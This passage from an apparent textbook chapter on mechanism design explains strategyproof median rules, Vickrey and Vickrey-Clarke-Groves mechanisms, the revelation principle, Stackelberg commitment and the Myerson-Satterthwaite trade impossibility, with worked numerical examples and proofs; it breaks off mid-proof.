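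In the last row, the committee uses the mean and everyone misreports as well as she can. The members at 10 and 90 report 0 and 100, the member at 40 reports 20, and the mean is 40. Nobody can do better by changing her report. If the middle member's peak is 20 instead of 40, she will report 0, and the mean will be 33⅓, which is also the median of 10, 20, 90 and the two fixed votes. So the committee could replace the mean with this median rule and get the same result from honest reports.

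The theorem is easy to prove for two voters, where there is one fixed vote. Weymark shows that a strategyproof and efficient rule depends only on the reported peaks, so we only need to find the result for each pair of peaks. Let $b$ be the result when voter 1 reports 0 and voter 2 reports 100.

Suppose voter 1 reports some $x \le b$ instead of 0, and call the new result $c$. If $c$ were below $b$, a voter with a peak at 0 would gain by reporting $x$. If $c$ were above $b$, a voter with a peak at $x$ would gain by reporting 0. So $c = b$. By the same argument, voter 2 can lower her report from 100 to any $y \ge b$ without changing the result. So $b$ wins whenever the two peaks are on opposite sides of it.

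Now suppose both peaks are above $b$, with $x \le y$. By efficiency, the result is between $x$ and $y$. If it were above $x$, voter 1 could report $b$ and obtain $b$. Some voters with a peak at $x$ would prefer $b$, because $b$ and the result would be on opposite sides of $x$, and a single-peaked preference can rank two such points either way. So the result must be $x$. When both peaks are below $b$, the result is the higher peak, by the same argument. In each case the result is the median of $x$, $y$ and $b$. Anonymity covers the cases in which voter 1 has the higher peak.

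Moulin's other theorems drop some of the conditions. Without efficiency there are $n+1$ fixed votes, provided that the rule uses only the peaks. With three voters and fixed votes at 30, 30, 70 and 70, for example, the result can never leave the range from 30 to 70, even if everyone wants 10. Without anonymity, each set $S$ of voters has its own number $a_S$, which never rises as the set grows, and the result is

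$$\min_{S}\; \max\{a_S,\; x_i : i \in S\},$$

where $x_i$ is voter $i$'s reported peak. The voters in $S$ can keep the result at or below $a_S$ by all reporting the bottom of the scale. A dictatorship is the case in which every set that contains the dictator can push the result all the way down and no other set has any such power.

These rules are also *group strategyproof*, meaning that no group of agents can misreport together and leave every member better off. Suppose some members of the committee would all gain if the median rose above 40. Their peaks must already be above 40, so changing their reports cannot raise the median. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, point out that a group strategyproof rule must be efficient, because the whole electorate counts as a group. The converse is false, since the mean of the peaks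 is efficient but a single voter can manipulate it.

### When preferences are not single-peaked

Suppose the budget is for public schools, and the member with a peak at 90 would send her children to a private school if the budget were only 40. If she has to pay for private school anyway, she would rather pay low taxes, so she ranks 90 first, 10 second and 40 last. If she reports honestly, the median is 40. If she reports 10, two of the three reports are at 10, so the median falls to 10. That is further from her peak, but she prefers it to 40.

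Majority voting can also break down. If the member at 40 prefers 90 to 10, then one majority prefers 10 to 40, another prefers 40 to 90, and a third prefers 90 to 10. This is Arrow's cycle again, and one member whose preferences are not single-peaked is enough to cause it.

The organisers cannot solve this by rejecting full rankings that are not single-peaked, because that would just force voters who hold them to misreport, as Conitzer and Walsh observe. The median rule's guarantee therefore depends on voters actually having single-peaked preferences. That assumption is plausible for the temperature of a shared office, but less so for school budgets or for candidates whom voters judge on more than one issue.

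When a decision has several parts, a strategyproof rule can be inefficient. Barberà and colleagues describe three voters who decide which of three candidates to admit to a club, with two votes needed for admission. Preferences are *separable*, meaning that adding a candidate a voter considers good always makes the result better for her, and adding a bad one makes it worse. Voting honestly is then always best for each voter, so the rule is strategyproof. But suppose each voter detests a different candidate and likes the other two, and would rather admit nobody than all three. Each candidate gets two votes and the club admits all three, which every voter thinks is worse than admitting nobody, so the rule is inefficient. It is not group strategyproof either, because all three voters would gain by agreeing to submit blank ballots.

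### Charging for the item

Money makes a different restriction possible. Suppose agent $i$'s payoff is

$$v_i(x) - t_i,$$

where $v_i(x)$ is the value of alternative $x$ to her in money and $t_i$ is her payment. She may value the alternatives in any way at all. But an outcome now includes the payments, and nobody prefers to pay more. Agents therefore cannot hold every possible ranking of the outcomes, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply.

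The simplest case is the sale of one item. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey observed that bidding in an ordinary auction with rising bids stops at about the second-highest value, because only one bidder is still interested. A seller can get the same result from sealed bids by giving the item to the highest bidder and charging her the second-highest bid. According to Klemperer (1999), economists call this a Vickrey auction.

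Suppose the item is worth 10 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is 7. Any bid above 7 wins her the item for 7. If the highest rival bid is 12, she can win only by bidding above 12, and she then pays 12 for something worth 10 to her. She can't do better than bidding 10 in either case, because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she wins.

Vickrey compared this with the "Dutch" auction used for flowers in the Netherlands, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. A bidder who waits for a lower price gains more if she wins but is more likely to lose, so she has to guess what the others will do. With $N$ bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, Vickrey found that in equilibrium each bids a fraction $(N-1)/N$ of her value, or two thirds if there are three bidders. The seller's average revenue is the same in both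 auctions, and Roger Myerson's work later explained why.

### The general payment rule

Suppose a designer wants to choose the alternative with the highest total value from several. She asks all the agents for their values and chooses the alternative $x^*$ that maximises $\sum_j \hat v_j(x)$, where $\hat v_j(x)$ is the value agent $j$ reports for $x$. If she charged nothing, every agent would have a reason to exaggerate.

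Suppose instead that she pays agent $i$ the total value that the other agents report for $x^*$. Agent $i$'s payoff is then

$$v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*).$$

If agent $i$ reports honestly, this is exactly the total that the designer maximises, so lying cannot help her. Paying everyone so much would be ruinous, but the designer can take some of the money back. She may charge agent $i$ any amount $h_i$ that does not depend on $i$'s own report, because it will not affect what $i$ chooses to say. The payment is therefore

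$$t_i = h_i(\hat v_{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*),$$

where $\hat v_{-i}$ stands for the reports of everyone except $i$.

To prove that truth is optimal, fix the other agents' reports, honest or not. If agent $i$'s report leads to alternative $x$, her payoff is

$$v_i(x) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x) - h_i(\hat v_{-i}).$$

She cannot change the last term. If she is honest, the designer chooses the $x$ that maximizes the sum of the first two terms. No other report can lead to a larger sum, so the mechanism is strategyproof.

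The usual choice of $h_i$ is the highest total that the others could have had without agent $i$:

$$h_i(\hat v_{-i}) = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x).$$

Her payment then equals the loss that her presence causes the others, which is never negative. *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes the principle as charging each person the cost of her choice to everyone else. In the auction, the winner keeps the second-highest bidder from getting the item, so she pays the amount that bidder offered.

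Economists call these *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms*. In *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, Clarke (1971) applied the idea to goods that everyone must consume in the same quantity, such as street lighting. In his scheme, the government assigns each person a share of the cost. When the cost per unit is constant, she pays her share plus any net loss her report causes the others, calculated from their reports and their shares.

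Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a company whose head depends on division managers for information. Each division keeps its own profit and receives from the head the profit she expects the other divisions to earn, given the messages she has received, minus a constant. Groves proved that honest messages and good decisions are then an equilibrium. This is weaker than strategyproofness because each manager's best choice may depend on the others also being honest and deciding well. He noted that giving every manager a share of the total profit would work too if the head collected that profit herself. But one manager's bad decision would then reduce everybody's pay, whereas under his own scheme a manager's pay depends on the others' messages but not on their later decisions.

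### A worked case with three alternatives

Three agents have to choose a, b or c, and they value them as follows.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 15 |

If everyone is honest, c wins. Without agent 1, the other two could have had a total of 11 from b or c. They get 11 from c, so agent 1 does not reduce their total and pays nothing. Without agent 2, the others could have had at most 10. They get 10 from c, so agent 2 pays nothing either. Without agent 3, alternative a would have won with a total of 10. The others get only 9 from c, so agent 3 pays 1. The final payoffs are 4, 5 and 5.

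Agent 1 much prefers a and can force it by claiming that it is worth 20 to her, which raises its total above 15. But the others get nothing from a and could have had 11 without her, so she pays 11. She ends up with $10 - 11 = -1$ instead of 4.

Another way to see this is that the other agents' reports set a price for each alternative.

| | Price of a | Price of b | Price of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| For agent 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
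| For agent 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| For agent 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

An agent's report only picks an alternative from her row, and an honest report picks the one whose value to her most exceeds its price. Agent 3, for example, would gain nothing from a, 1 from b and 5 from c after paying, so her honest report picks c, and no other report would get her c for less than 1. All three agents would choose c even though they face different prices, and Clarke pointed out the same agreement in his own scheme.

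Clarke also tested the scheme with a leader-follower model, in which the leader knows how the follower responds to prices and misreports to change the follower's report. Under an ordinary tax that charges people in proportion to the benefit they claim, the leader succeeds by understating her own demand, which shifts part of the cost to the follower. Under Clarke's scheme, the follower does best by reporting her true demand for every quantity, whatever the leader does, so the leader cannot influence that report. Clarke added that the follower loses this protection if she reveals her demand at only one quantity, chosen in response to the leader's report. A leader who expects this can profit at the follower's expense.

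The payoff formula relies on Clarke's assumption that people's demand for the public good does not depend on their income. When it does, a large payment can change how much an agent values the alternatives, and the proof above no longer works. The formula also measures value by willingness to pay. If agent 1 is rich and the others are poor, her 10 may represent a smaller gain in wellbeing than their 5 or 6, but the designer gives it more weight.

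### Which other payments work

In 1977 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that if agents may have any values, every strategyproof mechanism that always chooses an alternative with the highest total value must use payments of the form above, with some choice of the $h_i$.

To see why, let $h_i$ be agent $i$'s payment plus the others' total value for the winning alternative, with the others' reports held fixed. The claim is that $h_i$ cannot depend on her own report. Two reports that lead to the same alternative must carry the same payment, or she would always choose the one with the lower payment. So $h_i$ could differ only between alternatives. Suppose it were 5 when x wins and 3 when y wins. Since any values are possible, her true values could make x the best alternative, with total value $T$ across all agents, and y worth $T - 1$. Honesty would then give her $T - 5$, while a report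 that leads to y would give her $(T - 1) - 3 = T - 4$. She would lie, so the mechanism would not be strategyproof.

This argument relies on there being agents whose values are exactly those that would tempt them to misreport. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that the conclusion still holds for many narrower sets of possible values, as long as one can move smoothly between any two members of the set.

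Green and Laffont took it for granted that the designer wants the highest total. Kevin Roberts asked in 1979 what else a designer could achieve with payments. He proved that if there are at least three alternatives, each of them can win and agents may have any values, then a strategyproof mechanism must choose the $x$ that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \hat v_i(x) + c(x),$$

where the weights $w_i$ are fixed, none is negative and at least one is positive. The numbers $c(x)$ are also fixed and can favour some alternatives over others. If only one weight is positive and the $c(x)$ are all equal, that agent is a dictator. Equal weights give the usual mechanism.

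In the worked case, doubling agent 1's weight changes the totals to 20, 11 and 19, so a wins. The designer has to divide agent 1's payment by that weight, so agent 1 pays 5.5 instead of 11 and ends up with 4.5, slightly more than the 4 she could have had from c without paying. Roberts's theorem is a counterpart of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for decisions with payments, and it leaves the designer much more freedom. The designer can choose the weights and favour particular alternatives, but cannot pursue aims that do not fit the formula, such as always choosing the best alternative for the worst-off agent.

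In an auction for one item, there are many more possibilities, because a bidder cares only about whether she gets the item and what she pays. Her type is a single number $\theta$. Let $q(\theta)$ be her probability of winning when she reports $\theta$, and $p(\theta)$ her expected payment. Myerson proved in 1981 that truth is her best report if and only if $q$ never falls as $\theta$ rises and

$$p(\theta) = p(0) + \theta q(\theta) - \int_0^{\theta} q(s)\,ds.$$

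His theorem concerns Bayesian incentive compatibility, so $q$ and $p$ are averages over what the others may report. A rule is strategyproof exactly when the same condition holds for every combination of the others' reports.

The derivation compares two types, $\theta$ and a lower type $\theta'$. Neither may gain by imitating the other, so

$$\theta q(\theta) - p(\theta) \ge \theta q(\theta') - p(\theta') \quad\text{and}\quad \theta' q(\theta') - p(\theta') \ge \theta' q(\theta) - p(\theta).$$

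Adding the two inequalities gives $(\theta - \theta')(q(\theta) - q(\theta')) \ge 0$, so the higher type must be at least as likely to win. The inequalities also imply that the two types' payoffs differ by at least $(\theta - \theta')q(\theta')$ and at most $(\theta - \theta')q(\theta)$. As the types get closer together, the rate at which the payoff rises approaches $q$. Adding up these increases from 0 to $\theta$ gives the integral, and the payment formula follows.

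If the highest rival bid in a second-price auction is 7, a bidder's probability of winning jumps from 0 to 1 when her bid passes 7. If she values the item at 10, the integral of that probability from 0 to 10 is 3, so she must pay $10 - 3 = 7$. But if the seller gives the item to the second-highest bidder, no payments can make honest bidding optimal. If two rivals bid 4 and 10, an honest bidder with a value of 7 would win and one with a value of 12 would lose. To stop the first from claiming 12, winning must cost at most 7 more than losing, but to stop the second from claiming 7, it must cost at least 12 more.

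The formula also explains Vickrey's comparison of auctions. In both auctions, the bidder with the highest value wins and a bidder with a value of zero expects to pay nothing, so $q$ and $p(0)$ are the same. The average payments must then be the same too, even though bidders have to guess their rivals' bids in one auction and can simply bid their true values in the other.

### Payments that do not balance

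In the worked case, agent 3 pays 1 and somebody has to receive it. If the designer divides all payments equally among the three agents, an agent can gain by misreporting. When everyone is honest, agent 1 gets back ⅓, which brings her payoff to 4⅓. If she claims that a is worth 14 to her instead of 10, c still wins, but agent 2 now pays 4 and agent 3 pays 5. Agent 1's share of the 9 is 3, so her payoff rises to 7.

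Green and Laffont showed that this problem has no general solution. Two agents who must decide on a project are enough to see it. Among the values they might have for it are $+1$ and $-1$. By the uniqueness result, agent 1 must pay some $h_1(v_2)$, less agent 2's value if the project goes ahead, and likewise for agent 2. For the two payments to cancel out, $h_1(v_2) + h_2(v_1)$ must equal the total value of the decision. That total is 2 if both agents have the value $+1$, and 0 in the other three cases. So

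$$h_1(1) + h_2(1) = 2, \qquad h_1(-1) + h_2(-1) = 0,$$
$$h_1(-1) + h_2(1) = 0, \qquad h_1(1) + h_2(-1) = 0.$$

The equations on the first line add up to 2 and those on the second add up to 0, but both lines contain the same four terms. So no payments can make honesty optimal, always lead to the best decision and always balance.

Clarke had already noticed that contributions under his scheme could exceed the cost of the public good. He suggested that the government estimate the excess in advance and hand it out before anyone reports, so that no report could affect a person's share. The budget then balances only on average. He also estimated the size of the excess under some simplifying assumptions. If each person's assigned price differs from the price she faces at the margin by a proportion $D$, the excess is a fraction

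$$\frac{D^2/2}{n-1}$$

of the total cost. With more than ten people and a difference of ten per cent, it is at most 0.05 per cent. On these assumptions, burning the money would be a small price to pay for good information.

In trade, the imbalance is a deficit that can be large. Suppose a seller can make an item for 3 and a buyer values it at 8. The buyer pays 3, the cost his presence imposes on the seller. The seller receives 8, the value her presence gives the buyer. Each gains 5, the whole benefit of the trade, and somebody else must cover the deficit of 5.

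Vickrey had met this problem in 1961, when he imagined a public agency that buys a commodity from all its producers and sells it to all its users. The agency asks for everyone's supply and demand curves and works out the competitive price. It then pays each supplier more than that price, with the extra depending on how far her supply lowers the price, and charges each buyer less. Each trader does best by reporting honestly, and the right quantities change hands, but the agency loses money. Larger firms also get better average prices than small ones, which gives firms a reason to merge. Vickrey tried to make the scheme cheaper, but concluded that every change either required outside knowledge of the correct price or gave traders a reason to misreport again. He doubted that the full scheme could be worth its cost.

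### Lying together

Suppose three agents value a project at $+4$, $+4$ and $-20$, after subtracting their shares of the cost. The total is $-12$. If everyone is honest, the project does not go ahead, and agent 3 pays 8 because the other two lose that much by her report. Now let agents 1 and 2 both report $+100$. The total is now 180, so the project goes ahead. Agent 1 pays nothing, because the other two reports add up to 80 and the project would have gone ahead without her. Agent 2 pays nothing for the same reason. Each of them gains 4, and agent 3 loses 20.

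An agent who lied alone would have lost money. If agent 1 reports $+100$ and agent 2 honestly reports $+4$, the project goes ahead only because of agent 1. Her report lowers the others' total from 0 to $-16$, so she pays 16 for something worth 4 to her. When both lie, each false report removes the other agent's payment. The mechanism is therefore strategyproof but not group strategyproof, and Barberà and colleagues cite the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves family as a standard example of the difference. Under the median rule, by contrast, exaggeration by one member of a group does not help the others.

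Clarke was not much worried about such agreements. He expected people to collude to reduce the excess of contributions over cost, and he thought they would seldom bother in a large group, where the excess is tiny. He also argued that such agreements would leave the quantity of the public good at its best level. The example contradicts both arguments. Agents 1 and 2 pay nothing when everyone is honest, so they have no excess payments to reduce. They gain by changing the decision, which leaves the group as a whole 12 worse off.

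The agreement requires some trust. If agent 2 keeps her promise to report $+100$, agent 1 does just as well by honestly reporting $+4$, since the project goes ahead and she pays nothing either way. But agent 2 would then owe 16. Neither agent gains or loses by breaking her own word, so the mechanism gives them no incentive to keep the agreement, and two strangers might well decide against it.

Old friends might not, and a person who can register under two names does not need a partner. In a second-price auction for one item, the conspirators also need a bribe from the winner, because a losing bidder who lowers her bid saves the winner money but otherwise gains nothing.

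## The revelation principle and the designer as first mover, 1972 to 1983

In the median rule and the Vickrey auction, people report their preferences and do best by reporting them honestly. A designer could instead hold a vote in several rounds, an auction in which everyone bids less than the item is worth to them, or a long negotiation full of bluffing. The possible mechanisms are endless, so proving that one of them is best seems hard. In the 1970s several economists found that a designer searching for the best mechanism needs to consider only direct mechanisms with truthful reports.

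### From Hurwicz to the revelation principle

The question grew out of an argument about socialism. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) recalls that economists could show that free markets allocate goods efficiently under some conditions, but this didn't prove that a command economy would do worse. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that all economic institutions have to communicate what scattered individuals know, and Leonid Hurwicz later expressed this idea mathematically. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), Hurwicz introduced the general definition of a mechanism in 1960, in terms of messages and outcomes.

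In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz asked whether participants would want to send the messages the designer hopes for, and introduced the term *incentive compatibility*. He also proved that even with two people and two goods, no strategyproof mechanism always reaches an efficient allocation that leaves both at least as well off as before they traded.

Gibbard gave the first version of the revelation principle, in which an administrator plays each player's dominant strategy for her. In 1979, Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin extended it to Bayesian equilibrium, as did Myerson, whose paper had circulated since July 1977 as *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*. Bengt Holmström, Robert Rosenthal, and Milton Harris and Robert Townsend also found it independently.

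### The proof

Take any mechanism. Agent $i$ sends a message $m_i$, and $g(m_1,\dots,m_n)$ is the resulting outcome, including any payments. Her strategy $s_i$ specifies which message she sends for each type she might have. Now let the agents report their types to an administrator, who sends the messages for them. The result is a direct mechanism:

$$f(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n) = g\big(s_1(\theta_1),\dots,s_n(\theta_n)\big).$$

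Suppose first that each agent's strategy is dominant. Then for every message $m_i$ and all messages $m_{-i}$ from the others,

$$u_i\big(\theta_i, g(s_i(\theta_i), m_{-i})\big) \ge u_i\big(\theta_i, g(m_i, m_{-i})\big).$$

This remains true if $m_{-i}$ contains the messages that the administrator sends for the reports $\theta_{-i}$, and $m_i$ is the message $s_i(\theta_i')$ that he would send if agent $i$ reported $\theta_i'$. With these substitutions the inequality becomes

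$$u_i\big(\theta_i, f(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})\big) \ge u_i\big(\theta_i, f(\theta_i', \theta_{-i})\big),$$

so the direct mechanism is strategyproof.

In a Bayesian equilibrium, each agent's message only has to be best on average, given that the others follow their strategies:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\theta_i, g(s_i(\theta_i), s_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))) \mid \theta_i\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\theta_i, g(m_i, s_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))) \mid \theta_i\big].$$

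Replacing $m_i$ with $s_i(\theta_i')$ again turns this into the condition that $f$ is Bayesian incentive compatible. In both cases, an agent who could gain by lying to the administrator could have gained in the original mechanism by sending another type's message.

In Vickrey's analysis of the Dutch auction, three bidders with values between 0 and 1 each offered two thirds of their value. The administrator can instead sell to the bidder who reports the highest value, for two thirds of that value. A bidder with a value of 0.9 then pays 0.6 if she wins, and on average she can't do better by reporting another number. But if she found out that the others had reported 0.3 and 0.45, she would report 0.5 and pay about 0.33. The new mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible but not strategyproof, because it preserves the kind of equilibrium the Dutch auction had.

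The designer also needs to know how the values are distributed. Otherwise he can't work out that two thirds is the right fraction. Because he does the agents' calculations for them, the principle gives no guidance when real agents could not have found their best strategies. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences therefore presents direct mechanisms as a tool for analysis. A researcher finds the best one and then looks for a realistic institution with the same results.

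### The designer as leader

A seller has an item that is worth nothing to her. It is worth either 4 or 10 to the only buyer, with equal probability. If she asks him for its value and charges whatever he reports, he always reports 4, so she earns 4. If she commits to a price of 10, he buys only when it is worth 10 to him, and she earns 5 on average.

This price can be written as a direct mechanism in which a buyer who reports 10 gets the item and pays 10, and one who reports 4 gets nothing and pays nothing. The buyer can't gain by lying. If his value is 10, his payoff is zero whichever value he reports. If his value is 4, reporting 4 gives him zero and reporting 10 loses him 6.

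The revelation principle makes it possible to prove that the seller can't do better with any mechanism at all. Let $q_4$ and $q_{10}$ be the chances that a buyer gets the item after reporting 4 or 10, and let $p_4$ and $p_{10}$ be his average payments. A buyer with a value of 4 takes part only if $p_4 \le 4q_4$. One with a value of 10 is honest only if

$$10q_{10} - p_{10} \ge 10q_4 - p_4.$$

Together these imply that $p_{10} \le 10q_{10} - 6q_4$. The seller's average revenue is therefore

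$$\tfrac12(p_4 + p_{10}) \le 5q_{10} - q_4 \le 5.$$

If she offers any chance of a sale at the lower value, she loses more in payments from the higher-value buyer than she gains. She would earn 7 if she could see the buyer's value, so his private information costs her 2.

The seller is a Stackelberg leader whose commitment is the mechanism and whose Stackelberg value is 5. As in the games with mixed strategies, she relies on a tie being broken in her favor, because a buyer with a value of 10 is indifferent about buying at a price of 10. Here she can break the tie herself at little cost by charging 9.99.

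When there are several agents, the followers respond to one another as well as to the mechanism, so their joint response is an equilibrium. Conitzer's method for finding the best commitment considers each possible follower response in turn. Under the revelation principle, the designer needs to consider only honest reporting, because a mechanism can be redesigned to carry out any other response on the agents' behalf.

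### Honest and obedient

Many plans depend on what people do as well as on what they report. An insurer, for example, can't see how carefully a customer drives. In 1982 Myerson extended the revelation principle to such cases. Each agent confidentially reports her type to a mediator, who then privately recommends an action, which she doesn't have to follow. The plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest and obedient.

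The mediator in the proof does more than Gibbard's administrator. Given an equilibrium of some other mechanism, he works out which messages the agents would have sent, what the mechanism would have told them to do, and what they would then have done, and he recommends those actions. Myerson observes that anyone who gained by deceiving or disobeying this mediator would also have gained by deceiving or disobeying herself in the original mechanism.

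A mechanism that deters lying alone and disobedience alone may still fail to deter the two together. Suppose a firm offers one contract to experts and another to novices, and that working hard reduces either one's payoff by 2. A novice succeeds half the time if she works hard and never otherwise. An expert always succeeds if she works hard and three-quarters of the time otherwise. The novice's contract pays 4 for success. The expert's contract pays 4.5 for success and charges her 4.5 for failure. An expert can then expect the following payoffs.

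| | Works hard | Takes it easy |
|---|---|---|
| Admits she is an expert | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Claims to be a novice | 2 | 3 |

An expert who works hard and reports honestly loses if she only slacks off or only lies, but gains if she does both. The firm can prevent this by paying her 5 for success and charging her only 4 for failure, which raises both payoffs in the top row by 0.5.

In the version for one agent, the designer is the *principal*. Let $\pi(x,a;\theta)$ be the probability that the principal does $x$ and recommends action $a$ when the agent reports $\theta$, and let $V(x,a;\theta)$ be the agent's payoff. The condition for honesty and obedience is

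$$\sum_{x,a}\pi(x,a;\theta)\,V(x,a;\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_{x,a}\pi(x,a;\theta')\,\max_{a'}V(x,a';\theta)$$

for all types $\theta$ and $\theta'$. The maximum on the right allows a liar to choose her best action afterwards, and the case $\theta'=\theta$ covers an agent who is honest but disobedient. If there are finitely many types, actions and choices of $x$, the principal can find her best plan by linear programming, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities.

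### Contracts, games and information as one problem

Myerson's method requires the principal to have a finite list of possible actions, but a leader picking a mixed strategy or an employer picking a wage has infinitely many. In *Generalized Principal-Agency*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2024) let the principal choose any point $x$ in a convex set, meaning a set that contains every average of its members. They assume that the agent's payoff is linear in $x$, apart from a constant, and that averaging two choices never hurts the principal. Several well-studied problems satisfy these assumptions.

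| Problem | What the principal chooses | The agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Contract design | A payment for each possible result | Expected payment minus the cost of her action |
| Stackelberg game | A mixed strategy | Expected payoff against that strategy |
| Information design | What the agent comes to believe | Expected payoff given that belief |
| Selling information | A belief and a price | Expected payoff given that belief, minus the price |

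In the last two problems, the beliefs must average out to the agent's initial beliefs, since a principal who controls information can't shift an informed agent's beliefs in the same direction every time. Gan and colleagues add this as a constraint on the average of $x$.

Their *succinct revelation principle* adds that the principal never needs more than one choice of $x$ for each combination of reported type and recommended action. In the earlier Stackelberg game, where the leader chooses Up or Down, suppose that after a certain report she plays Down with probability 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half, and recommends Right in both cases. She could play Down with probability 0.7 every time instead. An honest follower would still prefer Right, and both players' average payoffs would stay the same. The change can't give the follower a new reason to lie about his type, because after lying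 he could no longer respond differently to 0.6 and 0.8.

The argument fails if the principal can choose only from a finite list, because the average of two choices may not be on it. When the argument works, the best mechanism is a table with at most one entry for each type and action. The incentive constraints multiply two unknowns, the probability $\pi(a;\theta)$ and the choice $x^{a,\theta}$. Gan and colleagues treat the product as a single unknown, which makes the problem convex and solvable in polynomial time. In some contract problems no exact optimum exists, because the principal can always do slightly better by offering a larger payment with a smaller probability. Their algorithm then comes as close to the best value as she likes.

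A leader in a Stackelberg game can earn much more by asking the follower's type. Suppose a leader chooses A or B and earns 1 if the follower cooperates. Half of followers gain 1 by cooperating when she plays A and lose 2 by cooperating when she plays B. The other half have the reverse preferences. Anyone who refuses gets zero. A follower cooperates only if the chance of his preferred action is at least two thirds, so no single mixed strategy attracts both types, and the leader earns at most 0.5 on average. If she promises to play whichever action the follower says he prefers, everyone cooperates, nobody wants to lie, and she earns 1.

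Followers' interests rarely fit together this neatly. Gan and colleagues proved that finding the best single strategy for each reported type is hard even to approximate, but the problem becomes tractable again when the leader may also randomise among strategies and recommend actions. Their results assume the leader knows which types are possible and how likely each is. She needs this to work out which lies might tempt a follower. If she has to learn it from the followers' behaviour, they have a new reason to fake their payoffs.

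### When the leader is one of the agents

So far the leader has been the designer. In *Mechanism Design for Single Leader Stackelberg Problems*, Garg and Narahari (2008) study a designer who asks one agent to report first and announces her report to the others before they make theirs. They define incentive compatibility separately for this leader and for the followers. Honesty must be optimal on average for the followers, whatever report the designer announces. The leader judges each report by the worst equilibrium for her that it might bring about among the followers, whereas a strong Stackelberg equilibrium resolves ties in her favor.

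Under a strategyproof rule, honest reporting remains an equilibrium because nobody's best report depends on what the others report. For Bayesian equilibrium, Garg and Narahari prove a revelation principle only for the followers. The usual proof would also cover the leader if each of her moves could lead to only one response. But the direct mechanism may have additional equilibria, and a leader who fears the worst of them may prefer to lie.

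Their main example is an online marketplace where a buyer reports what an item is worth to her. The marketplace announces her report to the sellers as the *reserve price*, the most she will pay. The sellers then report their costs, and the seller who reports the lowest cost wins if it is below the reserve price. In the second-price version, the winner receives the next-lowest reported cost, or the reserve price if no other seller reported a cost below it.

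Suppose an item is worth 0.8 to the buyer, and the only seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the buyer reports a value of $r$, the seller accepts with probability $r$, in which case she pays $r$. Her average payoff is $r(0.8-r)$, which is greatest at $r = 0.4$. Reporting her true value would earn her nothing, because she would pay what the item is worth to her. Garg and Narahari (2005), in *Design of Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Stackelberg Problems*, find that reporting half her value is optimal for any number of sellers with costs of this kind. The sellers have no reason to misreport their costs.

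In the first-price version the winner receives the cost he reported, so sellers overstate their costs. The 2005 paper claims that the buyer is honest in this version, but the 2008 paper finds that neither side is. The case of one seller confirms the later result. The seller reports a cost equal to the reserve price whenever his true cost is lower, so the buyer faces the same calculation as before and again reports 0.4.

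Her report of 0.4 is a lie to the marketplace, but it also serves as a binding commitment to the sellers not to pay more. The marketplace could make honest reporting optimal for her by setting the reserve at half of whatever she reports, and the purchases and payments would be the same as when she lied.

As Garg and Narahari recount, in 1985 Jacques Crémer and Michael Riordan studied mechanisms for public goods in which honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone except the agent who reports first. They found a condition under which such a mechanism always makes the best decision and balances the budget. Green and Laffont had shown that this is impossible in general if honesty has to be a dominant strategy for everyone.

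### Trades that honesty rules out

A mechanism can still be inefficient even if it only has to make honesty optimal on average. Myerson gives an example in which an object is worth 0 or 80 to its owner and 20 or 100 to a possible buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. Trade is worthwhile unless the owner's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. Suppose a mediator asks for both values and sets a price halfway between them whenever trade is worthwhile. An honest owner with a value of 0 gets 10 or 50, for an average of 30. If he claims 80 instead, he sells for 90 half the time, for an average of 45.

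To make him honest, the mediator has to turn down some good trades. Call an owner with a value of 0 or a buyer with a value of 100 *eager*. Myerson considers plans that treat the two sides alike. Two eager traders always trade at 50. If only one of them is eager, they trade with probability $q$, and the eager one makes a profit of $y$. An eager trader is honest if

$$\tfrac12 qy + \tfrac12(50) \ge \tfrac12 q(100-y), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q \le \frac{25}{50-y}.$$

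The other trader refuses to trade at a loss, so $y$ can be at most 20 and $q$ at most 5/6. When only one trader is eager, one worthwhile trade in six falls through. An outsider could prevent this by paying each trader 10 whenever both report being eager. Every worthwhile trade could then go ahead, and the outsider would pay 5 on average.

The plan also relies on secrecy. If an eager owner learned that the buyer had reported 100, he could expect about 67 from claiming a value of 80, but only 50 from reporting honestly. So a mediator can't announce one trader's report before asking for the other's, the way the marketplace announces the reserve price.

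In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved a general result for traders whose values can vary continuously. If the two ranges of values overlap, so that trade may or may not be worthwhile, no mechanism can meet all four of these conditions:

- trade takes place whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does;
- honest reporting is Bayesian incentive compatible;
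- neither trader expects to lose by taking part;
- nobody outside the bargain has to pay a subsidy.

The proof is short when both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. By the reasoning behind Myerson's payment formula, a buyer's payoff must rise with his value at a rate equal to his chance of trading. If trade is always efficient, a buyer with value $v$ trades with probability $v$, so his payoff is at least $\int_0^v s\,ds = v^2/2$. The average of this over all buyers is 1/6. By symmetry the seller must also get at least 1/6 on average. But the whole gain from trade averages

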